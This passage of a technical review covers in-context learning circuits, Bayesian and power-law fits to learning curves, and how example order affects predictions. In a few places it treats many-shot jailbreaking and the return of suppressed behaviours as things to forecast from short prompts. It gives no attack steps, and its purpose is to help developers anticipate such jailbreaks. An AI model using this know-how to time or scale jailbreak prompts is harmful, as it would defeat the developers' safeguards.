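Each task had only 100 test queries, so small differences mean little, but the capitalization result is clear. When the examples were kept separate, the model did no better with ten than with one, so the rise in the learning curve depends on information passing between examples. On the past-tense task, most of the rise remains when the examples are kept separate. The additive log-odds equation treats examples as independent sources of evidence, which describes the past-tense circuit reasonably well but the capitalization circuit poorly.

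Bakalova and colleagues call the exchange of information between examples *contextualization* and its collection at the final separator *aggregation*. Contextualization happens mostly in the lower half of the layers. Aggregation happens in the middle and upper layers, where the function-vector heads perform much of it. By changing what each connection carried, they found that contextualization mainly passes on the kind of input and output, such as that the answers are cities. Aggregation usually carries the relation between input and output, so mismatched pairs such as "Canada: Beijing" ruined performance on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, for which pairing any athletes with any sports was enough.

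Aggregation doesn't depend on finding examples similar to the query. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the attention keys or queries used for aggregation with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy changed by at most four points. The reader heads, by contrast, favour examples of the query's class, but the tasks also differ. Every country-and-capital pair is equally relevant to a question about Peru, whereas only the complaints in the foo and bar prompt show how to label another complaint.

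### A weighted combination of examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether the function vector of a whole prompt is a combination of vectors from its individual examples. They computed the function vector separately for each prompt instead of averaging over many. To get the vector for example i, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that example and the query. They then fitted

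$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

by least squares, with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The weight w₃, for instance, is the typical contribution of whichever example comes third. In Gemma-2 2B, with 3, 5 and 10 examples, the combined vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true one and a mean R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.875.

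This result is partly expected, because an attention head's output is always a weighted average of values. But the weights come from a softmax over the whole prompt, and hiding the other examples could have changed them in ways that no fixed set of weights would match. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the directions of the example vectors as a control, the fit fell to almost nothing. In a second control, they took the example vectors from other prompts for the same task and still often got a cosine of 0.80–0.85 and an R² of 0.70–0.80. Much of the fit therefore reflects what all prompts for a task have in common, and the evidence about individual examples is the difference between these scores and the original fit.

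That gap may close in longer prompts. In a small check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, cosines ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 and R² from 0.69 to 0.90. The weakest fit is no better than what the mismatched control usually achieved on shorter prompts.

Wang and colleagues also injected the combined vectors into prompts without examples, and this recovered most of the accuracy that the true vectors gave. In the 20-shot check, the combined vectors reached between 82% and 112% of that accuracy. For each vector, the researchers tried many layers and strengths, up to 25 times the original length in Gemma-2 2B, and kept the best result. The test is therefore evidence that the combined vectors point in the right direction, but it can't show whether their original length grows with the number of examples.

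This weighted sum is closer to an average than to the running total of evidence in Bayes' rule, because a head has a fixed amount of attention and a tenth example takes some of its share from the other nine. The average becomes more accurate with more examples as their individual quirks cancel out. Averaging would also make the vectors shorter and more alike, as Li and colleagues observed in Gemma 3. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a compatible conjecture, that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and works like a single representative one. If the heads are averaging, the steady growth in log-odds that the belief equations describe must come partly from something else, such as later layers that respond more strongly to a cleaner vector.

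### Ambiguous examples and Bayes' rule

Some examples fit more than one task. "Let: let" could be the past tense or copying, while "make: made" can only be the past tense. Under Bayes' rule, an example equally likely under both tasks adds nothing to the log-odds, however often it occurs.

To see whether models discount such examples, Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. They ran each prompt normally and with attention between examples blocked. The fitted weights for five past-tense examples in Gemma-2 2B were:

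| Position | Example | Weight, examples isolated | Weight, examples connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

When the examples were isolated, the last one had the largest weight even though it was ambiguous. Connecting them raised the clear examples' share of the total weight from 46% to 77%. Attention also shifted toward the clear examples. In prompts where three of the ten examples were clear, those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples when isolated, barely more than the 30% an equal split would give, and 61% when connected.

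This is much closer to the Bayesian answer but still well short of it, since the ambiguous examples receive 39% of the attention. The weight of 0.21 on the first one might be partly justified. "Let: let" can't distinguish the past tense from copying, but it is evidence against translation into French or naming capitals, and the first example in a prompt provides most of that evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation.

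Contextualization could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend, through queries and keys, or what they retrieve, through values. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues paired queries and keys from one kind of run with values from the other, across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and arrangement. Connected queries and keys noticeably improved the vector in 146 of them. Connected values did so in 56, and were solely responsible in only three of those.

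Bakalova and colleagues had measured how much this affects accuracy. When seven of ten past-tense examples were ambiguous, the full model was right 95% of the time, but the circuit without contextualization was right only 56% of the time. A larger circuit with many connections between examples reached 90%. They then replaced what the final separator received from some of the examples with activations from other prompts. Replacing the ambiguous examples' activations made little difference. Replacing the clear examples' activations with ones from a fully ambiguous prompt reduced accuracy to 2%, as one would expect. More surprisingly, replacing them with activations from a prompt in which every example was clear also reduced accuracy, to 46%.

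So a clear example's effect depends on whether the model has processed it alongside ambiguous ones. Under Bayes' rule, if the examples are independent, "make: made" supports the past tense equally strongly whatever the other examples are. The difference would make sense if the heads are averaging. Ambiguous examples add zero to a sum and leave it unchanged, but in an average, each one that receives attention dilutes the clear examples. The model has to shift attention towards the clear examples to get the same result.

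Wang and colleagues also proved that this shift is optimal in an idealized model with one attention head and two possible tasks. When a prompt contains at least one clear example, every optimal solution that beats chance gives no attention to the ambiguous ones. This is consistent with how Bayes' rule treats ambiguity, but learning in this model can't be gradual, because one clear example identifies the task. If two-thirds of examples are ambiguous and each is drawn independently, the task would be identified in 33% of prompts after one example, 70% after three and 98% after ten. Averaged over prompts, this gives a smooth curve that rises fastest at the start, although the belief in each prompt changes in one jump.

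### More signal through the same heads

Wessel provides the clearest measurements of how a circuit changes with the number of examples, using the ABA and ABB patterns from the previous section. The circuit has three stages. *Abstraction heads* at the last word of each example encode that word's role in the pattern, such as "same as the first word". *Induction-stage heads* at the query continue the pattern of roles to predict the next role, and *retrieval heads* fetch the word that fills it.

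Wessel paired prompts that had the same final words but opposite rules and patched one head's output from one prompt into the other. A head's score is the resulting change in the logit difference between the two answers, in nats. The table gives scores, averaged over both rules, for one leading induction-stage head in each model, along with Gemma's accuracy on ABA.

| Examples | Gemma 2-2B accuracy | Gemma 2-2B head | Llama 3.1-8B head | Qwen 3-4B head |
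| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 1.40 | 1.47 | 2.20 |
| 2 | – | 2.73 | 2.55 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 93% | 5.78 | 4.60 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.02 | 6.39 | 1.67 |

The Gemma head's eightfold increase, from 0.9 to 7.4, is for the ABB rule alone. Wessel scored heads only on prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, Gemma answered a minority of ABA prompts correctly, and the ABA score there comes from those prompts, on which its circuit already worked, so growth over all prompts may be larger.

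Some models rely on the same heads across shot counts more consistently than others. In Gemma and Llama, four of the top five induction-stage heads stayed in the top five from one example to ten. In Qwen only one did, and its score fell after two examples as other heads became more important. Most of these had already ranked fairly high, so Qwen seems to shift its reliance among heads it was already using. But a forecast based on Qwen's leading head would have been wrong about the direction of change.

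Wessel then tested whether the circuit was already usable before the prompt had enough examples to make it effective. Patching the activations of all three stages from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised Gemma's ABA accuracy from 17% to 88%. The single example was the last of the ten, so the words matched. Patching random heads instead gave 9% accuracy.

Patching also worked in prompts with no examples. The abstraction stage cannot operate there, so Wessel patched only seven induction-stage heads and nine retrieval heads, out of the model's 208. ABA accuracy rose from 1% to 56%. Patching the retrieval heads alone gave 18%, so the full effect did not come simply from copying the answer in through those heads. The same two words produced an ABA or an ABB completion depending on which prompt supplied the activations. This is strong evidence that the later stages exist in the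 weights but lack input when the prompt has no examples.

Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel ablated the retrieval heads and to 65% when the induction-stage heads were ablated instead. The vector can therefore replace much of the induction stage's output, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the vector into a word.

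The patching results are better evidence of how the model normally works than the injection results, because patched activations keep their natural size. Injection reached 86% accuracy only with a vector 25 times its original length. Accuracy was 2% at the original length and 22% at 100 times that length. Shih and colleagues' function vectors also worked only at unnatural lengths.

### From a growing signal to a learning curve

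None of these studies derives the learning curve from the growth of the signal. Wessel comes closest by reporting head scores and accuracy at the same shot counts, but gives no equation connecting them. Adding up the head scores wouldn't provide one, because retrieval heads partly pass on what the induction-stage heads already contributed, so the sum would count some of the signal twice.

Even the growth of a single head's score has more than one possible explanation. A head whose attention scores never changed would still give the examples a larger share of its attention as their number increased, for the same reason as in Gao and Gao's read law. Suppose each example has a weight of 1 in the softmax and everything else has a total weight of 6, a value chosen here to fit the Llama head. With N examples, their share of attention is then N/(N + 6). Compared with the share at one example, this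 is 1.8 times as large at two examples, 2.8 times at four and 4.4 times at ten. The Llama head's score grew by factors of 1.7, 3.1 and 4.3 at the same numbers of examples.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the fit uses one adjustable constant to match three ratios and assumes that the score is proportional to attention. A power law, the form that Bigelow and colleagues use for evidence, also describes the Llama head reasonably well if the score grows as N^0.64. The two curves are almost identical at ten examples, where Wessel's measurements stop, but they diverge in longer prompts. By 50 examples, the fixed head's score would be about 6 times its one-example value and close to its limit of 7 times, while the power law predicts about 12 times and has no limit.

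## Which account predicts shot counts not yet measured

Behavioural laws and circuits could both help predict what a model tested with up to eight examples will do with a hundred, but researchers have tested them on different quantities. Arora et al. and Bigelow et al. compare their laws with the probability of an answer, while Gao and Gao compare their read law with the attention a head gives to matching examples. None of the three studies tests both kinds of explanation on the same learning curve.

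Their errors aren't on the same scale either. An error of 0.05 means 5% of the average answer probability in Arora and colleagues' tests, but five percentage points of one head's attention in Gao and Gao's. The read law alone can't convert attention into an answer probability, so for now we can only assess each account on its own test.

### Predicting a curve from its first 5%

Arora and colleagues ran the most direct test. For the five sizes of GINC model that learn in context, they fitted each law to the first part of every learning curve and scored it on the rest. Their main result comes from fitting to the first 5% of the points, but they also tried larger shares. The table gives the error on the points not used for fitting as a fraction of the mean probability, averaged over the five sizes.

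| Share of the curve fitted | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.0814 | 0.1138 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0611 | 0.0572 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0354 | 0.0356 |
| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0286 | 0.0287 |

When fitted to 5% of the curve, the Bayesian law had the lowest error at every model size. Its error was less than twice its error when fitted to the whole curve, while the bounded power law's error was about four times as large. The four laws ranked in the same order in a second set of models, which Arora and colleagues trained for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal computation.

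That lead disappears with 10% of the curve, where the power law has a slightly lower average error and does better at three of the five sizes. With 20% or more, the laws are practically tied.

The first 5% gave the fits very little data, at most about five shot counts per concept for the longest examples and 13 for the shortest. A GINC model's context window holds 1,024 tokens, enough for about 93 ten-token examples with their delimiters, or about 256 three-token ones. The logistic and bounded laws each have four constants per concept, including the shot count where the improvement begins and the loss that remains at the end, and five early points can hardly determine both of these. The Bayesian law has about as many constants as the power law, but all five concepts share its priors and its efficiency coefficient, K, so the data for each concept help to estimate the shared constants.

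How the constants are shared seems to matter at least as much as Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues tested three versions of their law. In the main version, each task assigns one probability to its own examples and another to examples from all other tasks. The second version has the same number of constants but groups the mismatched probabilities by the task that produced the examples. Its error was 0.0603, barely better than the power law's. The third version shares no constants. It fitted complete curves better than the other two, but its extrapolation error was 0.1820, the worst of any law. All three versions follow from the same derivation, so the main version's good result depends on how it simplifies that derivation.

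The test was also fairly favourable to the Bayesian law, since GINC is synthetic data that largely matches the derivation's assumptions. With five equally common tasks, the prior log-odds for each are only about −1.4, so the curve starts rising almost at once. A behaviour that a developer has trained a model to avoid would start much lower, and its curve could stay nearly flat over the first few shots. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GINC models to suppress tasks, but for those models they report only fits to complete curves.

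The same is true of their real models. The largest model in the extrapolation test has 114 million parameters, while the largest model fitted on a complete curve has 405 billion. They write in their abstract that Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviours will return, but on real models this refers to how well a law fits a curve already measured. The stored probabilities cover every shot, so they would be enough to run the 5% test on real models too.

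### Why early measurements can't settle the curve

More precise measurements of short prompts would help less than one might expect. Consider two laws for the log-odds of a demonstrated answer:

$$-4 + \sqrt{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -3 + 0.721\,\ln N$$

The first law is Bigelow and colleagues' equation without steering, with the constants from the earlier worked example. The two laws agree at one and four shots and differ by only 0.09 nats at two, but the first crosses zero at 16 shots and the second at 64.

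| Shots | Probability under −4 + √N | Probability under −3 + 0.721 ln N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 23.7% | 18.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 26.9% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 50% |

At two shots, these laws predict 7.0% and 7.6%, which are hard to tell apart. Suppose the log-odds on individual prompts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1 nat. This is plausible, since reordering the examples alone moved Gao and Gao's margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. Averaging over 100 sequences, the number Bigelow and colleagues used, would then leave a standard error of 0.1 nats, which is larger than the gap between the two predictions in log-odds. Making the gap twice the standard error would take about 550 sequences. At eight shots the gap is 0.33 nats, so about 40 sequences would be enough. Doubling the prompt length once more therefore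 helps far more than repeating short prompts many times.

A measurement with no examples would distinguish these two formulas, because the logarithm makes the second formula's probability zero there. But changing the second formula slightly, to −4 + log₃(1 + 2N), removes this difference. The changed formula equals −4 + √N at zero, one and four shots, and stays within about 0.05 nats of it at two and three. It crosses zero at 40 shots.

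The problem also exists within a single law. Bigelow and colleagues' equation has a free constant, α, for diminishing returns. If the log-odds are −3 at one shot and −2 at four, every α from 0 up to 1 gives a curve through both points. The crossover comes at 10 shots when α = 0 and at 16 when α = 0.5. It approaches 64 as α approaches 1, because the power law turns into a logarithm. A forecast from short prompts therefore depends heavily on a constant that those prompts barely determine.

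In the equation, a steering vector adds the same amount to the log-odds at every shot count. Steering can therefore bring the crossover within the measured range, but it doesn't show how evidence grows beyond that range. Bigelow and colleagues tested predictions on held-out steering magnitudes but never on held-out shot counts. One could run that test on their existing data by fitting the equation to the 13 shot counts from 0 to 16 and predicting the results for the 12 from 20 to 128.

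Until someone does this, the sensible way to forecast a model's response to a long prompt is to fit several laws that match its responses to short ones and report the range of their crossovers. For the two laws in the table, that range is 16 to 64 shots. A developer who wants to prevent a jailbreak should plan for the lower number.

### The logistic law is also a belief model

The logarithmic law in that table isn't an arbitrary invention. It is the belief implied by the logistic law, whose formula for the loss is

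$$L = \frac{A}{1 + (N/N_c)^{\alpha}} + B$$

Now let w stand for a belief in the demonstrated task, with log-odds that grow with the logarithm of N:

$$w = \sigma(\alpha \ln N - \alpha \ln N_c)$$

The fraction multiplying A in the first formula is exactly 1 − w, so the loss can be rewritten as

$$L = w\,B + (1-w)(A+B)$$

This is the average loss of a learner with two hypotheses. The loss is B if the demonstrated task is right and A + B if the alternative is right. The log-odds of the demonstrated task are −α ln N_c after one example, and the evidence from N examples adds α ln N. With α = 0.721 and N_c = 64, the log-odds are −3 + 0.721 ln N, as in the worked example.

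The logistic law still differs from the Bayesian law in two ways. First, it averages losses instead of probabilities. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under the other. At even odds, averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, while averaging the losses corresponds to a probability of 0.52. Second, and more important for long prompts, its evidence grows with ln N instead of N, so the tenth example adds only about 0.1α nats.

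This limits the logistic law's usefulness as a control. It does significantly better than the Bayesian law on real models, but that doesn't show that those models have nothing like a belief. They could just as well have one, with evidence growing more slowly than the number of examples, as Bigelow and colleagues assume. Averaging over prompts with different starting points could also flatten the curve and make evidence seem to grow slowly. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to fit individual prompts or vary only the law's evidence term.

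### The read law on shorter and longer prompts

If we knew how each head in a circuit responds to more examples, we might be able to derive the shape of the curve instead of choosing it. The read law is the closest thing we have to this, and Gao and Gao tested it on shot counts they hadn't used to fit it.

They kept each head's constants from the twelve-shot fit and predicted how much attention the head would give to the one matching label when each class had a single example. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, and the predictions were within 0.1 for 69% of heads in Qwen and 83% in Llama.

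That is a prediction about unseen prompts, but the errors aren't small compared with the values the law predicts. The head in the earlier worked example gives matching labels four times the weight of other labels and has a background weight of 10. With one example of each of two classes, it should give the matching label 4/15, or 0.27, of its attention, so an error of 0.07 would be about a quarter of the predicted value.

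Prediction in the other direction failed. Gao and Gao applied the same constants to eighteen-shot prompts with three to nine matching examples. They had decided in advance that the median error should be at most 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The law predicted too much attention for 92–94% of the heads.

The attention patterns show that the prediction failed because additional examples mostly took attention from the matching examples already in the prompt. The most selective heads put 0.34–0.36 of their attention on the sink in Qwen and 0.42–0.45 in Llama, at both prompt lengths and for every number of matching labels. Total attention on matching labels also stayed nearly constant as the prompt grew, with one Qwen head giving 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine.

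The fit could not reveal this because all the prompts Gao and Gao used for fitting had twelve examples. Changing the number of classes changed the proportion of examples that matched the query, from a half down to a sixth. A learning curve usually keeps the classes fixed, so the proportion stays the same while the prompt gets longer. The twelve-shot data contain no information about the effect of length, so the extrapolation relied entirely on the assumption that each head's constants don't depend on it.

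One of those constants, the background weight, clearly should depend on length. It includes the words of the sentences, and an eighteen-shot prompt has about 50% more of them than a twelve-shot prompt. Letting this term grow would lower the predicted attention on matching labels, but it wouldn't explain why the sink's share stays fixed. Suppose the sink gets 0.35 of a head's attention at twelve shots, and the total weight of everything else grows by half. If the sink's score is fixed, its share should fall to 0.26. To keep the share at 0.35, the score has to rise by about 0.4 nats relative to the other tokens. Gao and Gao describe these fixed budgets but don't have an explanation for them.

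The two accounts make different predictions for even longer prompts if the attention budgets stay fixed. Under Bigelow and colleagues' equation with α = 0.5, the evidence doubles from 12 to 48 shots. Reader heads with a fixed attention budget would copy about the same amount of label information at both lengths, so the margin should level off unless later layers respond more strongly. On a different task, Wessel's head scores were still growing at ten examples in two of three models, so a fixed budget may not be typical of other circuits.

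Measuring the margin between foo and bar at 12, 24, 48 and 96 shots would show which prediction is closer. A plot of probabilities might not show this, because both predictions could look like the same plateau near 100%.

At least one earlier study tried to derive the shape of a learning curve from attention. Arora and colleagues took the power law from that study, which was about many-shot jailbreaking and supported the law with simplified derivations. They object that real curves level off at both ends, which the power law can't do near zero shots, so the derivations must miss the real mechanism. The objection is reasonable, but their own fits are weak evidence for it. On real models, the power law's average error is within 0.01 of the errors of the three laws that do level off, including the Bayesian law.

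### The tests side by side

| | Bayesian scaling law | Belief equation | Read law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | Arora and colleagues | Bigelow and colleagues | Gao and Gao |
| What it predicts | Answer probability | Answer probability | One head's attention to matching labels |
| Inputs needed | Answer probabilities at several shot counts | The same, at several steering magnitudes, plus a steering vector | Attention weights on prompts with known classes |
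| Free constants | 16 for five tasks | 4 for each model and dataset | 2 identifiable ones for each head |
| Held out | The last 95%, 90%, 80% or 50% of each GINC curve | Two or three neighbouring steering magnitudes at a time | Prompts with one example per class, and eighteen-shot prompts |
| Largest shot count | About 256 on GINC; on real models, as many as fit in 90% of the context window | 128 | 18 |
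| Largest model | 114 million parameters for extrapolation, 405 billion for fits | 70 billion | 4 billion |
| Known failure | No lead over the power law once 10% of the curve is available | Behaviour drifts to 50% at large steering magnitudes | Too much predicted attention at eighteen shots |

On present evidence, the Bayesian scaling law is the best supported account for predicting unmeasured shot counts, because it is the only one that has done so successfully in a test on answer probabilities. However, that test used small models and artificial data, and the law led the alternatives only when the starting segment was very short. The belief equation has been accurate on much larger models but has not been tested this way. The read law failed a comparable test on attention, with errors in the direction that matters for long prompts.

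Fitting the read law to the 140 Qwen heads that read labels also takes 280 constants, and the result still isn't an answer probability.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A behavioural law takes much less computation to obtain than a circuit explanation. Measuring an unsteered learning curve at Bigelow and colleagues' 25 shot counts, with 100 sequences at each, takes 2,500 prompts and requires only the output probabilities. In one of their experiments, Gao and Gao removed 640 heads of a Qwen model one at a time and measured the effect on 384 prompts, or about 246,000 combinations of head and prompt. They repeated this screening for each model size.

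The computation is modest, since Gao and Gao ran their interventions on a single H100 graphics processor. It is harder to design the controls and to know when the list of heads is complete. Before screening the last eight layers of Qwen with ordinary words as labels, Gao and Gao predicted that at most ten more heads would matter, but they found 37. All this work used short classification prompts in which the researchers knew the right class of every example.

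Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. These decisions suggest that fewer people will work towards a circuit-based forecast, but they don't show that one is impossible, because they reflect priorities as well as difficulty.

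In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about the underlying science. The essay's working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural, understandable parts, and Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata also proposes running large-scale experiments with AI agents, which could make the screening and the controls much less work.

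Even so, a clear description of each part wouldn't be enough to forecast a learning curve. Gao and Gao could describe what the readers do but still predicted their attention incorrectly at eighteen shots, because they didn't know how the scores change with length. Measuring those scores at 100 shots would require running a 100-shot prompt, which would already give the answer probability. A circuit is therefore useful for forecasting only if researchers can work out the effect of length from the weights or from short prompts.

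## When prompts with the same number of examples give different answers

Any forecast made from a learning curve assumes that prompts with the same number of examples have the same effect. But these prompts can differ in the order of their examples, how often each label appears, or whether an example is wrong. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels the effects of order, but label frequency and wrong examples change the average itself.

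### Why a Bayesian learner ignores order

Suppose a learner believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads. For any given θ, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability θ × θ × (1 − θ). The sequence tails, heads, heads has the same probability, because the factors are the same in a different order. The two probabilities stay equal when the learner averages over its prior for θ, so both sequences lead to the same prediction for the next flip. Similarly, the order of labelled sentences in a prompt doesn't affect the learner's prediction if it treats them as independent given the concept.

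Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, if a model's probabilities for sequences of every length don't depend on order, then under mild conditions the model behaves as if it had a prior over some hidden θ and updated it by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this connection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to test the Bayesian account on data whose order carries no information.

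### The martingale test

Trying every order of a long sequence is impractical, so Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability instead. Say the learner has seen n flips, Z₁ to Zₙ. Swapping the next two flips can't change any probabilities, so the learner must make the same prediction for both:

$$P(Z_{n+2}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

We can also work out the left side by going through the possible results of flip n+1:

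$$P(Z_{n+2}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) = \sum_{z'} P(Z_{n+1}=z'\mid Z_{1:n})\;P(Z_{n+2}=z\mid Z_{1:n},\,Z_{n+1}=z')$$

Together, these imply that the learner's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after one more flip, weighted by the probability it assigns to each result. This is the *martingale property*, and it means that data a Bayesian learner generates from its own predictions won't change those predictions on average. For example, a learner that starts with every θ equally likely and sees one head gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Another head would raise its prediction to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as its current prediction.

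A language model can make up its own data by continuing the sequence. Falck and colleagues gave models real data, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the predictions drifted on average and whether later values correlated with earlier ones as they should. They compared the results with the range a reference Bayesian model would produce. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

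| Data | Real values | Generated values | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips with 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly within range, except GPT-4 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

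Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the number of real flips grew. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The results rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the others, because rare lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of lapsing at each flip would lapse at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues note this problem, which is why they kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers. The test also differs from a learning curve because it depends on how a model responds to text it has generated, rather than to examples that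 someone else wrote.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found a different pattern in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer a commonsense multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already held five answers drawn independently from the model. This is consistent with the coin results, because those models had 50 real flips in the prompt before they generated anything. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

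### A learner that passes the test and still cares about order

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how models update on coin flips. Every model they tested started out biased towards heads. Telling the base models in words how biased the coin was barely helped, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing them actual flips helped more. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap.

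They then used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. An ordinary Bayesian learner keeps a count of heads, h, and a count of tails, t, including some starting counts for its prior. Gupta and colleagues let old flips fade by multiplying both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

$$h \leftarrow \gamma h + 1_{\text{heads}},\qquad t \leftarrow \gamma t + 1_{\text{tails}},\qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

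With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values of γ were below 1 for all eight models, ranging from 0.31 to 0.91. The value was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

These are large departures from order-independence. After four heads followed by four tails, with both counts starting at 1, a learner with γ = 1 gives heads a probability of 50%, and reversing the sequence makes no difference. At γ = 0.88, the probability is 39%, or 61% for the reversed sequence. At γ = 0.47, the two probabilities are 5% and 95%.

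Yet this learner satisfies the martingale property for every value of γ. If it currently predicts p and its counts add up to S, its expected prediction after one more imagined flip is

$$\frac{\gamma\,pS + p}{\gamma S + 1} = p$$

So passing a martingale test doesn't show that a model ignores order. The test can only count against exchangeability.

A model with a γ below 1 could still be Bayesian in a broader sense. The coin in this experiment did change, and a Bayesian learner that suspects a change should give recent flips more weight. Gupta and colleagues set exchangeability aside and ask only whether the updates look Bayesian. Either explanation is a problem for the behavioural laws, because they give later examples no extra weight.

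### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. Let b be the ideal Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over orders. Then

$$\underset{g}{\text{average}}\; KL(b\,\|\,q_g) = KL(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J$$

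The left side is the expected extra loss from using one order picked at random. The first term on the right is the extra loss of the averaged prediction, and J, which is never negative, is the loss added by using a single order instead of the average. In the example with four heads and four tails, the two predictions average to exactly 50%, so the first term is zero and all the extra loss is J. J is only 0.025 nats at γ = 0.88, but almost 0.9 nats at γ = 0.47.

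The measured losses were small for simple sequences. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 7B was 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the 14B model was 0.011 bits worse. These figures come from mixing a 1% share of a uniform guess into each prediction. At that length, a predictor that copies the observed frequencies does almost as well, so short sequences are a better test of whether the predictions are Bayesian. After four symbols, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the symbols, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies. This is good evidence for the "in expectation" part of the paper's title, at least for counting symbols.

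On other tasks, the effect of example order on the loss varies. Chlon and colleagues tried 16 orders of eight examples with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The probability of the right answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders, and averaging the predictions lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats. On factual questions with unordered passages of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token in Qwen and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. These reductions measure how much sensitivity to order raises the loss, but not how Bayesian the averaged model is, because these tasks have no known ideal prediction.

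Much of the order effect seems to come from how transformers encode position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance across orders in Qwen fell 21-fold on a symbol-prediction task, and the loss rose only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. But the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 on a task where the first example had a special role, so models need position information for some prompts.

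They also trained small transformers with no position encoding, and the order effect disappeared. But those models were built to combine their inputs without regard to order. In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model can use the first example when it processes the second, but not the other way around. Order would therefore matter even without a position encoding.

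### The brake heads

Order can matter much more when the examples are labelled. *Order Matters* (2025) describes early work in which Zhao and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points just by reordering the examples, and Lu and colleagues found that bad orders could reduce accuracy to nearly chance on sentiment and news classification.

In Gao and Gao's circuit, the effect starts with the reader heads. Their attention scores rise by 0.5–0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention of an otherwise equal first label. A group of 24 *brake heads* in layers 22–34 of Qwen counteracts this by lowering the logit of the most recent label. Ablating them made the model favour whichever label came last. It also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating random heads raised it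 by 0.22. The brake heads thus reduce the bias towards recent labels but also weaken the model's average preference for the correct label.

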